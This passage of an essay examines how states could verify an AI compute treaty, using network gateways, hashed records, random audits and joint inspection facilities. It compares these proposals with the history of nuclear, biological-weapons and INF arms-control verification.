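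Neither side has to trust the other's processors. The line that carries the hashes runs through an optical splitter, a passive component that diverts some of the light to the host's equipment. The host can check that only hashes leave the building but cannot interfere with the inspectors' copy. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a secret number before either is revealed, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side can control the result.

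Hashes alone do not show what the host computed. Someone has to check the data behind a few of them, but the host will not hand over its models or its customers' messages. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative therefore proposes a second facility, a data centre that both states have verified and can run computations without exposing private information. Inspectors choose a hash, the host brings the matching data to the facility, machines there check it, and only an answer in an agreed format leaves the building. Because this facility could be small and new, both sides could watch every stage of its construction, which they can hardly do for the hundreds of thousands of chips already in use.

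Power meters provide a rougher check. If a site with 29,000 chips declares work for 20,000 but draws as much power as if all were busy, the host has to explain the other 9,000. Baker and colleagues include this kind of accounting among their methods, but researchers first have to learn how much power a given job should need.

The gateway is of limited use for verifying a clause about training. Cankaya and colleagues designed it for data centres that answer customers' requests, where the results of any undeclared work would have to leave through the cables. During training, most of the traffic stays inside the building, so the gateway might stop a host from taking out a secretly trained model but would not directly reveal the training. The team plans to add taps inside the data centre to detect it. They also estimate that, in the worst case, a host could get around the existing design and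 smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days by hiding it in a large cluster's ordinary answers.

With the engineer's additions, the clause continues:

> All links between a declared site and the outside world pass through gateways that both parties have inspected. The inspecting party receives only hashes. On request, the host brings the matching records to a jointly guarded facility, where both parties' machines check them.

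### What the mathematics hides and what it costs

The cryptographer's cheapest contribution is the commitment, such as a hash of a record. Altering a single character of the record changes its hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second record with the same hash, so a host that has handed over the hash can't later pass off a rewritten record as the original. If the host mixes in a random number before hashing, the inspectors learn only that some record existed at that time. Without the random number, they could hash guesses about a short record until one matched. Hashing takes very little compute compared with training. The host also has to store the records, but Cankaya and colleagues expect storage to be a negligible part of a data centre's cost.

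Commitments make random checks possible. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them at random, they have a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ of finding at least one false record. With 1 per cent of records false, 300 checks give them a 95 per cent chance. With 0.1 per cent false, they need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The total number of records hardly matters, so a huge data centre needs about as many checks as a small one. A cheat can avoid detection by falsifying very few records, but would gain little, since 0.1 per cent of the example run is the work of 29 chips.

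Random checks deter only a host that wants to keep its cheating secret. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a working draft, Cankaya borrows an adversary model from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. A party in this model does not cheat if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the loss it would suffer if caught, exceeds the expected gain. With a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to be only slightly larger than the gain. If inspectors rely on visits and have a 10 per cent chance of choosing the right site, the loss has to be more than ten times the gain.

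The model does not fit a government that is about to leave the agreement. New START let a party withdraw on three months' notice, which is almost as long as the example run. A negotiator who saw the cryptographer's assumption would want a longer notice period, or a rule that monitoring continues until any run under way ends.

Random checks also go wrong when honest records fail. Suppose one honest record in 1,000 fails for an innocent reason, such as a faulty memory chip. With 300 checks, inspectors would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. With 3,000 they would almost always get one, and they could no longer tell a cheat from an honest host by a single failure. Innocent faults are common in large clusters. Cankaya and colleagues use figures from Meta's training of Llama 3, which imply about one unexpected interruption per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 29,000 chips would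 have about 14 interruptions a day and 1,400 during the run.

A reader who commented on Cankaya's draft thought a cheat could stay within the normal level of false alarms until inspectors learned to ignore them. The same reader called assigning blame the least specified part of the proposal. Cankaya accepts that governments would have to agree on an investigation process that reliably ends in a finding of error or malice. Negotiators have to decide how many failures justify a visit from inspectors, and engineers can inform that decision by measuring how often machines fail when nobody is cheating.

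Each check also takes computing time, because Cankaya's draft relies on repeating the host's computation and comparing the results. If the example run were divided into a million equal records, one chip would take about 69 hours to repeat each record. A joint facility with 300 chips could repeat 300 records in just under three days.

That is too optimistic for training. Each step starts from the model state that the previous step produced, so inspectors can repeat part of the training only from a point where the host saved that state. If the host saves it once an hour, each check covers an hour of work by all 29,000 chips. Three hundred such checks would repeat an eighth of the run and occupy the 300-chip facility for more than three years. Inspectors might instead ask the host to save the state at random moments, and they would then repeat only the next few seconds of training, but the host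 would have to interrupt its work and store very large files.

The repeated computation also has to give the same result as the original. Another objection in the comments was that one inconsistent component in the software would spoil the comparison. Cankaya replied that, in his tests, models gave identical results under fixed conditions when answering questions, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had published code that guarantees this. The critic conceded the point for answering questions but not for training. Cankaya would start with answering questions, the easier case, and rely on audits of finished models until methods for training are ready. If he is right, the clause in the Venice statement concerns the harder problem, training.

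If the host could give a zero-knowledge proof that it had carried out the declared computation, nobody would have to repeat the computation to check it. But producing such a proof takes far more work than the computation itself. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which a modern chip completes in about a second or less. If a proof takes 1,000 times as much work as the computation, proving the whole example run would occupy 29 million chips for 100 days. Proving only 300 of the million records would occupy all 29,000 chips for another 30 days. Cankaya treats these proofs as a possible replacement for repeated computation, if they ever become practical.

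Secure computation lets two parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing each other that data. It is far too slow for training, because the parties' machines have to exchange messages throughout the calculation. But it would work for checking one side's list of chips sold by manufacturers against the other side's list of chips at declared sites, a smaller task that the treaty also requires. Existing methods can compare lists of a million entries in minutes or less and reveal only the chips missing from the second list. The host would not have to disclose where the other chips are, which might make a chip count easier for Beijing to accept.

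The three professions together can produce at least a partial answer to each of the six questions.

| Question | Draft answer | Mostly the work of |
|---|---|---|
| What is the limit? | Parties must declare runs of 10²⁶ operations or more; they may still carry them out | Negotiator |
| What does each party declare? | Each such run 30 days ahead, and every site with 1,000 or more AI chips | Negotiator |
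| What do inspectors measure? | Hashes of traffic, electricity use, and whether sampled records give the same result again | Engineer and cryptographer |
| Who inspects, and with what access? | Officials of the other state, with permanent gateways and short-notice visits to declared sites | Negotiator and engineer |
| Would they catch a violation in time? | At declared sites, 300 checks a month would expose 1 per cent false records with 95 per cent probability; for hidden sites there is no figure | Cryptographer |
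| How are secrets protected and disputes settled? | Hosts show records only to machines in the joint facility; a commission meets within 15 days of an unexplained failure | All three |

Hidden sites are the main weakness of the draft. Another reader pointed out that Cankaya's system fails if a government can build a data centre that the other side doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed, and said the solutions were likely to be more political than technical. Finding hidden sites would depend on satellites, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and records of chip sales. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, cites an American intelligence primer on identifying objects by their physical emissions. A former inspector could probably contribute more here than a cryptographer.

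### Who wrote the detailed proposals

Specialists did not write most of the main reports on verification, which suggests that other people can also write in this much detail. Besides the Oxford report and the one by Baker and colleagues, two others matter for this comparison. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that studies catastrophic risk from AI, published an overview in 2024. In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne and others described "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which a small processor and a tamper-resistant enclosure accompany each AI chip and check what it does.

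| Report | Method | Main finding | Gap that the authors admit | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Survey of methods for three example policy goals | Physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet | Many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible | AI governance researchers |
| Flexible guarantees papers | Design of a device and its possible uses | Governments could check or limit chip use without seeing private data | The hardware is technically difficult to build securely | AI governance and hardware policy researchers |
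| Oxford | Analysis of five families of agreement under pessimistic assumptions | States could verify rules for data centres after about five years of serious effort | Rules for AI-enabled weapons remain very hard to verify | 27 authors, mostly in AI governance and political science |
| Baker and colleagues | Literature review, 18 expert interviews and original analysis | Six largely independent layers of checks could each detect violations | States could probably evade the technical layers until research advances | Technology policy and AI researchers |

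The Oxford authors make four pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, better algorithms quickly reduce the computation that a dangerous model needs, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and future treaties may regulate even that work. Baker and colleagues limited their scope to thousands of chips running for months, so a developer who split the example run among many small sites might fall outside it.

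The Oxford authors included a few specialists. Yanliang Pan works at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Vincent Boulanin at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and Ahmad Atamli, who studies computer security, at the University of Southampton. The report lists its authors roughly by contribution, and these three come eighth, twenty-first and twenty-sixth. Baker and colleagues got some of their expertise from interviews, and Kulp had already written about chip-based mechanisms for export control.

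So generalists can write detailed proposals if they have months to do it and can ask experts about particular points. This counts against the strong version of the composition view and suggests that the IDAIS scientists could have produced much more detail with a different assignment, or with a small working group between meetings. But the four reports are not independent examples, because members of the same small group worked on several of them. Scher and Aarne also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues. After several years on one subject, such people may no longer count as generalists.

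Researchers at Scher's institute drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under Article VII, an international technical body coordinates reruns of declared computations to check whether the declarations were accurate. The article also provides for limits on the speed of connections between chips. Large-scale training needs much faster connections than answering questions does, so slower connections would let a country keep using its chips while making a prohibited training run difficult.

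A detailed proposal can still be wrong, and writing one is easier than defending it against a determined critic. Cankaya published his draft hoping that experts in security, engineering and diplomacy would correct it. That process produced the objections about false alarms and hidden sites, which are more serious than any a consensus statement would have prompted, because the draft was specific enough to attack.

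### The Berkeley workshop and the missing hardware tests

The specialists have started to meet, though not at IDAIS. Around 40 people attended a two-day workshop in Berkeley, apparently in early 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, initiated it. Cankaya, who took part, lists Petrie, Kulp and two people from TamperSec, a company that makes tamper-proof enclosures for AI hardware, among the participants. His list, which is incomplete, includes no former treaty negotiator, and he appealed for more specialists, including "arms control and treaty verification veterans".

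The participants mostly agreed on what to build first. A host would declare its workloads, and inspectors would check them using devices that fit existing data centres and a separate facility that lets very little information out. The system would have to work between great powers without requiring either to trust the other's chips. This is essentially the engineer's part of the draft clause above.

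The participants were less certain about other matters. The strictest security standards for AI data centres may require encryption of internal traffic, which a network tap could not read, and they discussed ways around this. For demonstrations, they could choose programmable network cards, which are easier to use, or chips configured at the circuit level, which are easier to secure. They also had no clear answer on whether working technology would change any leader's mind. Some thought it would remove the most common argument for racing ahead, that the other side would cheat. Others thought governments currently want to accelerate for their own reasons.

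The participants also discussed when and how to involve Chinese researchers. They concluded that mainland China has a small AI safety community but essentially no community working on treaty verification. This is a serious problem because both countries would have to trust the verification system. Chinese officials will want Chinese engineers to have tried to break it, and they may see a finished American proposal as a trap. IDAIS, which did have Chinese participants, never produced a design as clear as the Berkeley group's.

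A larger meeting took place on 17 May 2026 alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main academic conferences on computer security. FAR.AI, which had helped run the first IDAIS meeting, hosted it with the Center for AI Safety, and more than 100 researchers and engineers attended, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The organisers wanted to bring machine learning together with cryptography and hardware security and to compare the assumptions behind existing proposals, according to *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)*. Treaties were one of several possible uses for verification on the agenda. Companies, for example, also want to prove to customers and auditors which model they are running.

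Laboratory evidence is much scarcer. Cankaya's comparison of repeated model outputs was tested on real chips, but it covers only one step of the process, and no one appears to have published a test of a complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, since earlier researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at the full rate. But those devices had one trusted owner, and nobody has shown that two hostile owners could share one.

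A demonstration could be as small as one server, one gateway and one machine to check the records. Cankaya and colleagues expect it to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and they want specialists in cybersecurity and physical security to attack the result. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also calls for a funded team of attackers with authority over the test plan and a duty to publish failures as well as successes. A successful attack would also help negotiators, who could still change the inspection rules before anyone had signed them.

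## What happened when specialists joined arms control talks

Experts who look for ways to defeat an inspection method can also make an agreement harder to reach. In 1959 American physicists described how a country might muffle an underground nuclear explosion, and negotiators for a complete nuclear test ban never found an answer that both sides would accept. Specialists took part in several other arms control efforts, and they should have made the results more precise if the composition view is right. If politics matters most, that precision should have had little effect on whether governments reached an agreement.

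Specialists can affect talks in three ways. They can make an agreement's text more precise by supplying numbers, instruments and procedures. They can show negotiators that a method works less well than they believe. They can also give opponents of an agreement grounds for delay, because opponents can quote any problem a specialist reports. The same finding may have both of the last two effects, and people at the time often can't tell which matters more.

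| Case | Specialists who took part | What became more precise | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conference of Experts, 1958 | Physicists and seismologists | A worldwide network of listening posts | A 1963 treaty that left out underground tests |
| Seismic stations near test sites, from 1986 | University seismologists | How explosions and earthquakes register close to a test site | No agreement directly |
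| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Weapons laboratory scientists | Ways to measure the size of an explosion | Ratification of a 1974 treaty in 1990 |
| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–1996 | Seismologists chosen by governments | Design of a global monitoring system | The 1996 test ban, which is not in force |
| Intermediate-range missiles, from 1987 | Radiation engineers and inspectors | How to tell a banned missile from a permitted one | A treaty that lasted until 2019 |
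| Biological weapons experts, 1992–1993 | Government scientists and diplomats | 21 possible verification measures | A protocol that failed in 2001 |
| Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002 | American, Russian and IAEA specialists | How to check weapon material without seeing its design | Nothing; no one has used the methods |
| Zero-knowledge warhead inspection, 2014 | A cryptographer and two physicists | How to compare two warheads and learn nothing else | Laboratory tests |

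The failures are more informative than the successes. Governments tend to send specialists to talks they already take seriously, so the successes may owe as much to the governments as to the specialists.

### The Geneva experts of 1958

Radioactive fallout from nuclear tests alarmed people around the world in the 1950s, and by 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were considering a test ban. They began with a technical meeting, the Conference of Experts, which opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958 and lasted seven weeks. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe an American delegation of three physicists, advised by about a dozen other scientists. The State Department sent only three fairly junior observers, while the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

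Underground tests were the most difficult to detect, because earthquakes produce similar signals. To tell the two apart, the experts chose to measure the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the ground should rise first at every distant station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground should drop first at some stations. The experts wanted clear readings from at least five stations for each event.

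This rule determined the size of the network. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts and wanted to use existing earthquake stations to monitor underground tests. Western scientists objected that a station's owner could switch a few wires to reverse its readings and make an explosion look like an earthquake. William Penney, who led the British scientists, suggested aiming for five kilotons instead, with 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. Both sides accepted a system based on his proposal.

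The Soviet Union would have hosted 15 to 20 of these posts, each with a staff of 30 or more, according to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a contemporary account for the CIA. The Soviet delegates also agreed to let foreign observers join flights over Soviet territory to collect radioactive debris. According to *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the experts expected 20 to 100 suspicious events a year that the network could not identify, and inspectors would have had to search 40 to 80 square miles for each one.

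The experts therefore specified what to measure and how likely the network was to identify a violation, and they partly settled who would have access. This is what the composition view predicts, though their narrow assignment and the seven weeks they had may also explain it. They did not settle who would decide when to inspect. Western delegates wanted inspectors to visit the site of every unidentified event, while the Soviets wanted a veto. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) points out that the report was also ambiguous about who would work at the posts.

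Many American delegates arrived at the meeting suspecting that the Soviets wanted a weak system so that they could test in secret. But the Soviet scientists pressed for a network that could detect explosions as small as one kiloton, which a country planning to cheat would have been unlikely to request. Scoville reports that every Western representative he discussed this with had changed his mind.

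### How the experts' figures came undone

On 22 August, the day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a suspension of tests on the basis of the experts' report. The report's conclusions about underground tests relied on just one nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier.

In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests. The strongest signals were about 60 per cent as large as the Rainier data had suggested, and the first movement of the ground was harder to read. American seismologists concluded that what the experts had written about five-kiloton explosions applied more nearly to 20-kiloton ones, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, which records a meeting of senior officials on 30 December. James Fisk, who had chaired the American delegation in Geneva,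 warned the officials that further tests might raise or lower the estimate. They agreed to show the new data to the Soviets within a week.

This was a case of false confidence, and the officials were right to disclose it. But the next estimate was much further off. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew the right figure was about zero.

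Richards and Zavales trace the error to several mistakes that all pointed the same way. Romney thought there were about 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in the world each year, and the modern figure is about 7,500. He underestimated how faint a signal the network could detect. He also converted the yield of an explosion, *Y* kilotons, into a seismic magnitude *m* with a formula based on tests in Nevada:

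*m* = 3.9 + ⅔ log₁₀ *Y*

An event of magnitude 4.75 is then an explosion of about 19 kilotons. The rock at the main Soviet test site carries seismic waves much better, and seismologists later established the relation *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y* there, so the same magnitude means an explosion of only 2.5 kilotons. The network would have picked up much smaller Soviet tests than American officials believed.

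Meanwhile Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with close ties to the Air Force, had worked out how to hide a test. If a bomb explodes in a large enough cavity, the surrounding rock springs back instead of crushing, and much less energy goes into seismic waves. Latter calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, while a panel of American scientists expected a factor of about ten. In 1966 the United States set off a small nuclear device in a salt cavity, and the signal was about 70 times weaker than normal, which confirmed Latter's principle.

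Latter's theory dealt with deliberate evasion, which the Conference of Experts had mostly left out. The experts had considered a host who tampers with a recording station, but critics complained that they had not discussed deliberate attempts to hide an explosion. Latter assumed a government with money, engineers and a strong motive, and a hardware security engineer would want to assume the same adversary for an AI agreement.

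The Soviets were outraged by the theory and asked why a country that was serious about an agreement would spend time and money on ways to evade it. An engineer who showed Chinese colleagues how to defeat a proposed data centre monitor might get a similar reaction, even if the aim was to improve the monitor.

Digging the cavity was much harder than calculating its effect. In 1962 American planners expected a cavity for an explosion of just 100 tons to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting on the cavity, even though they weren't trying to keep the work secret. A realistic assessment of cheating has to include the cost and the risk of discovery, which seismologists and physicists had no special ability to judge.

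When experts from both sides met again in late 1959, they could not write a joint statement on the new data, so each delegation attached its own conclusions. They argued, for example, about stations 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, where seismic waves arrive weakly. The Soviets wanted to leave these stations out when calculating magnitudes, while the Americans wanted to include them, which made the explosions look smaller and harder to detect. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, finds that the scientists disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and data.

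Some of the scientists also had a stake in continued testing. In 1957 Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence of the Livermore weapons laboratory told Eisenhower that the Soviets could cheat on a moratorium with secret tests, according to Physics Today. Lawrence was one of the three American delegates in Geneva the following year, although he fell ill and left halfway through. A dialogue on AI could have the same problem if its hardware experts worked for companies that sell chips or train models.

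### Twenty inspections or three

In February 1960 the United States proposed a ban on underground tests above magnitude 4.75, with about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviets later offered three a year.

The Americans calculated their number from the share of unidentified events that inspectors would need to visit to deter cheating. Richards and Zavales put this share at 30 per cent and Burr and Montford at 20 per cent, so the Americans must have expected between about 65 and 100 unidentified events a year.

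New research then cut this figure sharply. By 1962 American scientists expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events of that size in the Soviet Union each year. On the original reasoning, two to five inspections would have been enough, which is close to what the Soviets had offered. The Americans asked for eight to ten, then for seven in February 1963, according to Time's *World test ban chronology*. They had some technical justification, because they now also wanted to ban smaller explosions, which are harder to identify. But the two sides were mostly bargaining by this point. Members of the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

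Better seismology could not have changed the Soviet position much. Khrushchev told the British ambassador that the scientists who wanted inspections were trying to bring spies into the country. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", as Burr and Montford report.

The most useful idea of this period came from a track II dialogue. At a Pugwash conference in London in 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic recording stations, soon called "black boxes". The boxes would need no foreign staff, which avoided one of the main Soviet objections. Within months the Soviet government had proposed three sites and offered to let international personnel help install the boxes. The American government thought it might need as few as seven boxes. Governments can take up an unofficial proposal this quickly if it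 is specific enough. But the two governments still disagreed about whether the boxes should replace inspections, as the Soviets wanted, or be used alongside them.

The governments finally left underground tests out of the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. This removed the need for on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The treaty has five short articles and does not mention verification, because each side could detect tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space with its own equipment. Only one seismologist, Frank Press, travelled with the American negotiators to Moscow. When he asked to meet Soviet seismologists, his hosts said they were all away or unavailable.

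The specialists' doubts helped to prevent a complete ban, and many of them turned out to be wrong. In the early 1960s seismologists found a better way to tell earthquakes from explosions. An earthquake's surface waves are often five to ten times as strong as those of an explosion whose other signals match. By the late 1960s monitoring was as good as the Americans had wanted in 1963, even without the Geneva network. Richards and Zavales estimate that the network would have been about ten times better. Governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the treaty.

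The specialists still don't deserve all the blame for this. Even with an agreed number of inspections, Kennedy probably would not have found enough Senate votes for a complete ban. These doubts also led the US government to fund seismology, which is why the methods improved so quickly.

### Instruments at each other's test sites

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they did not ratify it for 16 years. American officials accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit, and the difference between the two countries' test sites made it hard to tell whether they had. A 150-kiloton test has a magnitude of about 6.1 under the formula for the Soviet site. The same magnitude gives a yield of roughly 470 kilotons under a Nevada formula published in 1981. Seismologists knew they had to correct for the difference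 between the sites, but they disagreed about how much.

In 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear testing, and the Reagan administration suggested that he was cheating. In *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), the American physicist Frank von Hippel recalls meeting Evgeny Velikhov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, in Copenhagen that October. Velikhov suggested inviting a credible third party to verify the halt. According to Amramina and Pilipenko in *Советско-американский проект*, the Academy signed an agreement on 28 May 1986 with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, to set up three seismic stations near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

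American university seismologists had the first station running by 9 July. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes the work. The seismologists drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep into granite to avoid surface noise, and Soviet staff lived at the stations to keep them running. The Americans also chose three matching sites in Nevada and California. One early recording, of an earthquake 626 kilometres away, contained clear high-frequency signals of a kind that could help tell earthquakes from explosions.

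The closest historical parallel to an AI dialogue with verification specialists is a project to convince sceptics that a test ban was verifiable. The participants used equipment to make their case instead of a declaration, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. They had no authority from Washington, and private foundations paid for most of the American work. In *Christopher Paine Oral History*, Paine, who was working on a bill in Congress to limit American tests, called the arrangement a breakthrough that national security hawks had often demanded.

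The scientists showed that the Soviet Union would accept foreign instruments near its most sensitive sites, but they could do so only because Soviet leaders wanted them to. The Reagan administration continued testing, and no treaty came directly out of the project. Amramina and Pilipenko's conclusion that organisations like these can achieve what politicians cannot therefore seems too strong. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (2026), von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, three of the physicists involved, write that such changes usually require long struggles by coalitions of key players and advocates.

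In 1987, the American and Soviet governments sent senior scientists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats with the 1974 treaty, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. The United States wanted to use CORRTEX, a system in which technicians lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows the size of the explosion. The Soviet Union preferred seismic measurements.

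The scientists' solution was to try the methods out. A December 1987 agreement let each side measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's test site, using either method, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. The two explosions took place in Nevada in August 1988 and in Kazakhstan that September. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) credits the experiment with the treaty's ratification in December 1990.

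Specialists removed an obstacle in this case, but governments had partly created it. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) note in *The Politics of Verification* that the two countries had observed the unratified treaty since 1977. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, argues on technical grounds that distant seismic stations could not measure yields accurately enough. This may have been true, but CORRTEX was a convenient answer for anyone who wanted to keep testing. It measures an explosion whose time and place inspectors already know, so it cannot find a secret one. The argument about how to measure large tests could therefore continue for years without bringing a complete ban any closer.

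The seismologists who did the technical groundwork for a complete ban on nuclear tests worked more quietly. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from Western, communist and non-aligned countries. The group was asked to design an international system for exchanging seismic data, but was not allowed to judge whether the system would be good enough to verify a ban, the question that had divided their predecessors in 1959. The scientists agreed on equipment, data formats and procedures, and tested the system in three international trials, the first in 1984.

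Governments began negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in January 1994 with a worked-out design and finished the text in 1996. The treaty provides for 50 main seismic stations and 120 auxiliary ones, a total coincidentally close to what Penney had proposed in 1958. The treaty is not in force because the United States, China and several other states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Most of the monitoring network is running anyway, and it has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

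### Neutrons from a closed canister

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and engineers found a measurement that could tell them apart. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. The plutonium in a warhead constantly emits neutrons, which pass through the wall of a missile canister, so inspectors could measure neutrons at several points along a closed canister and compare the pattern with reference measurements from known missiles. Fujimoto and Benz note that the method caused little disruption to the host's operations.

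The negotiators contributed as much to this success as the engineers. Because they had banned the whole missile type, inspectors only had to determine whether a canister contained the permitted missile or the banned one. The specialists worked out the details of the measurement after the governments had signed the treaty. An AI dialogue could likewise identify something worth limiting before anyone has finished an instrument to verify the limit, as long as the limit involves something physical that engineers can look for.

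The neutron detector worked only for the form of cheating it was designed for. When the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, it accused Russia of deploying a new cruise missile with a prohibited range, which the detector could not measure.

Another measurement of this kind did not lead to inspections. The podcast *The Reason We're All Still Here* recounts how American physicists took a radiation detector aboard a Soviet warship in the Black Sea in 1989 and measured a nuclear warhead, to prove to their own government that the Soviet Union was open to verification. The detector worked at close range. But the US Navy did not want Soviet inspectors on its ships, and in 1991 the two governments agreed only to tell each other how many nuclear cruise missiles they planned to deploy at sea.

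### Methods without an agreement

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and in 1991 its members asked a group of government experts to examine how compliance might be verified. The Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth chaired the group, which met four times in 1992 and 1993. The experts examined 21 possible measures, from satellite images and surveys of scientific publications to interviews, sampling and continuous monitoring at laboratories. For each, they described what it could detect, what it would miss and what technology it needed.

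The experts who studied how to verify a ban on biological weapons had no equivalent of the neutron detectors used in nuclear inspections. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and the host country can clean it before inspectors arrive. The experts concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could increase confidence that states were complying.

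Governments then negotiated a protocol from 1995 to 2001. The chairman's final draft was about 200 pages long, with declarations, visits and rules for investigations, so the specialists had plainly helped make the text precise. The United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials said the protocol would do little to expose cheating and would put trade secrets and defence research at risk. The experts' account of what inspections would miss supported the first objection. But the Bush administration was also sceptical of several other treaties, so it might have rejected the protocol even if the experts had been more optimistic.

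The Trilateral Initiative is an even clearer failure of politics. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began to develop ways to verify that plutonium from dismantled weapons would never go back into weapons. IAEA inspectors had to measure the plutonium while some of it was still shaped like weapon components, and neither country could let foreigners learn a secret design.

Specialists from the three parties solved this with an information barrier. Instruments inside a shielded enclosure check a few agreed properties, such as whether a container holds weapons-grade plutonium and whether the amount exceeds a set threshold. A simple computer compares the results with the agreed values and turns on a green or a red light. Inspectors never see the measurements. The host has to be sure that the enclosure leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to be sure that the host can't fake the green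 light. A jointly owned gateway at an AI data centre presents the same difficulty.

The parties had working prototypes and most of a model legal agreement when they ended the project in 2002. Neither government later placed any material under the arrangement. Better specialists would have made little difference, because the remaining step was a decision by the two governments. The composition view can explain why a text lacks detail, but this case shows that the detail may matter little.

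### A cryptographer and two physicists

An information barrier still measures the secret before hiding it. In 2014 Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston, physicists at Princeton, and Boaz Barak, a cryptographer then at Microsoft, published a design in *Nature* that never records the secret. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof to a physical object.

Suppose inspectors want to confirm that a warhead awaiting dismantlement is genuine, and they already have a reference warhead they trust. They send neutrons through each warhead into a set of detectors. An ordinary image of the neutrons that got through would reveal the design, so the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count before the measurement. If the host knows that a genuine warhead will add *N* counts to a detector, and the agreed total is *T*, the host loads *T* − *N*. If the warhead is genuine, the detector reads *T* after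 the measurement.

A genuine warhead therefore produces the same total everywhere, and the image is blank apart from random noise. If *T* is 5,000, the noise is about √5,000, or 71 counts, 1.4 per cent of the total. The noise depends only on *T*, so it reveals nothing about the warhead either. A fake warhead lets through a different number of neutrons in some places, and those places show up as bright or dark patches.

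The host could cheat by preparing a special set of detectors to match the fake. To prevent this, the inspectors choose at random which set goes with which warhead, after the host has loaded both sets. If the sets differ, the host has a 50 per cent chance of being caught in each round, and about a 97 per cent chance over five rounds.

Cryptographers and weapons physicists together found a different kind of answer, which either profession alone might have missed even with more time. A cryptographer would know how random challenges defeat cheating, but not which detectors can store a count without electronics that someone might tamper with. Weapons physicists had worked on warhead inspection for decades and had mostly tried to build better barriers.

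Progress since then has been slow. In 2016 Goldston, Glaser and others tested the method on patterns of small aluminium and steel cubes, and the detectors revealed when two patterns differed. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has developed a related method that distinguishes isotopes better. No government appears to have tried either method on a real warhead, and no treaty uses them.

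The design also relies on negotiators for its first step. The inspectors need a reference warhead that is certainly genuine, and the best way to get one is to take it from a missile picked at random at an active base. They can do that only if an agreement gives them access to the base.

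## What it takes to bring the specialists in

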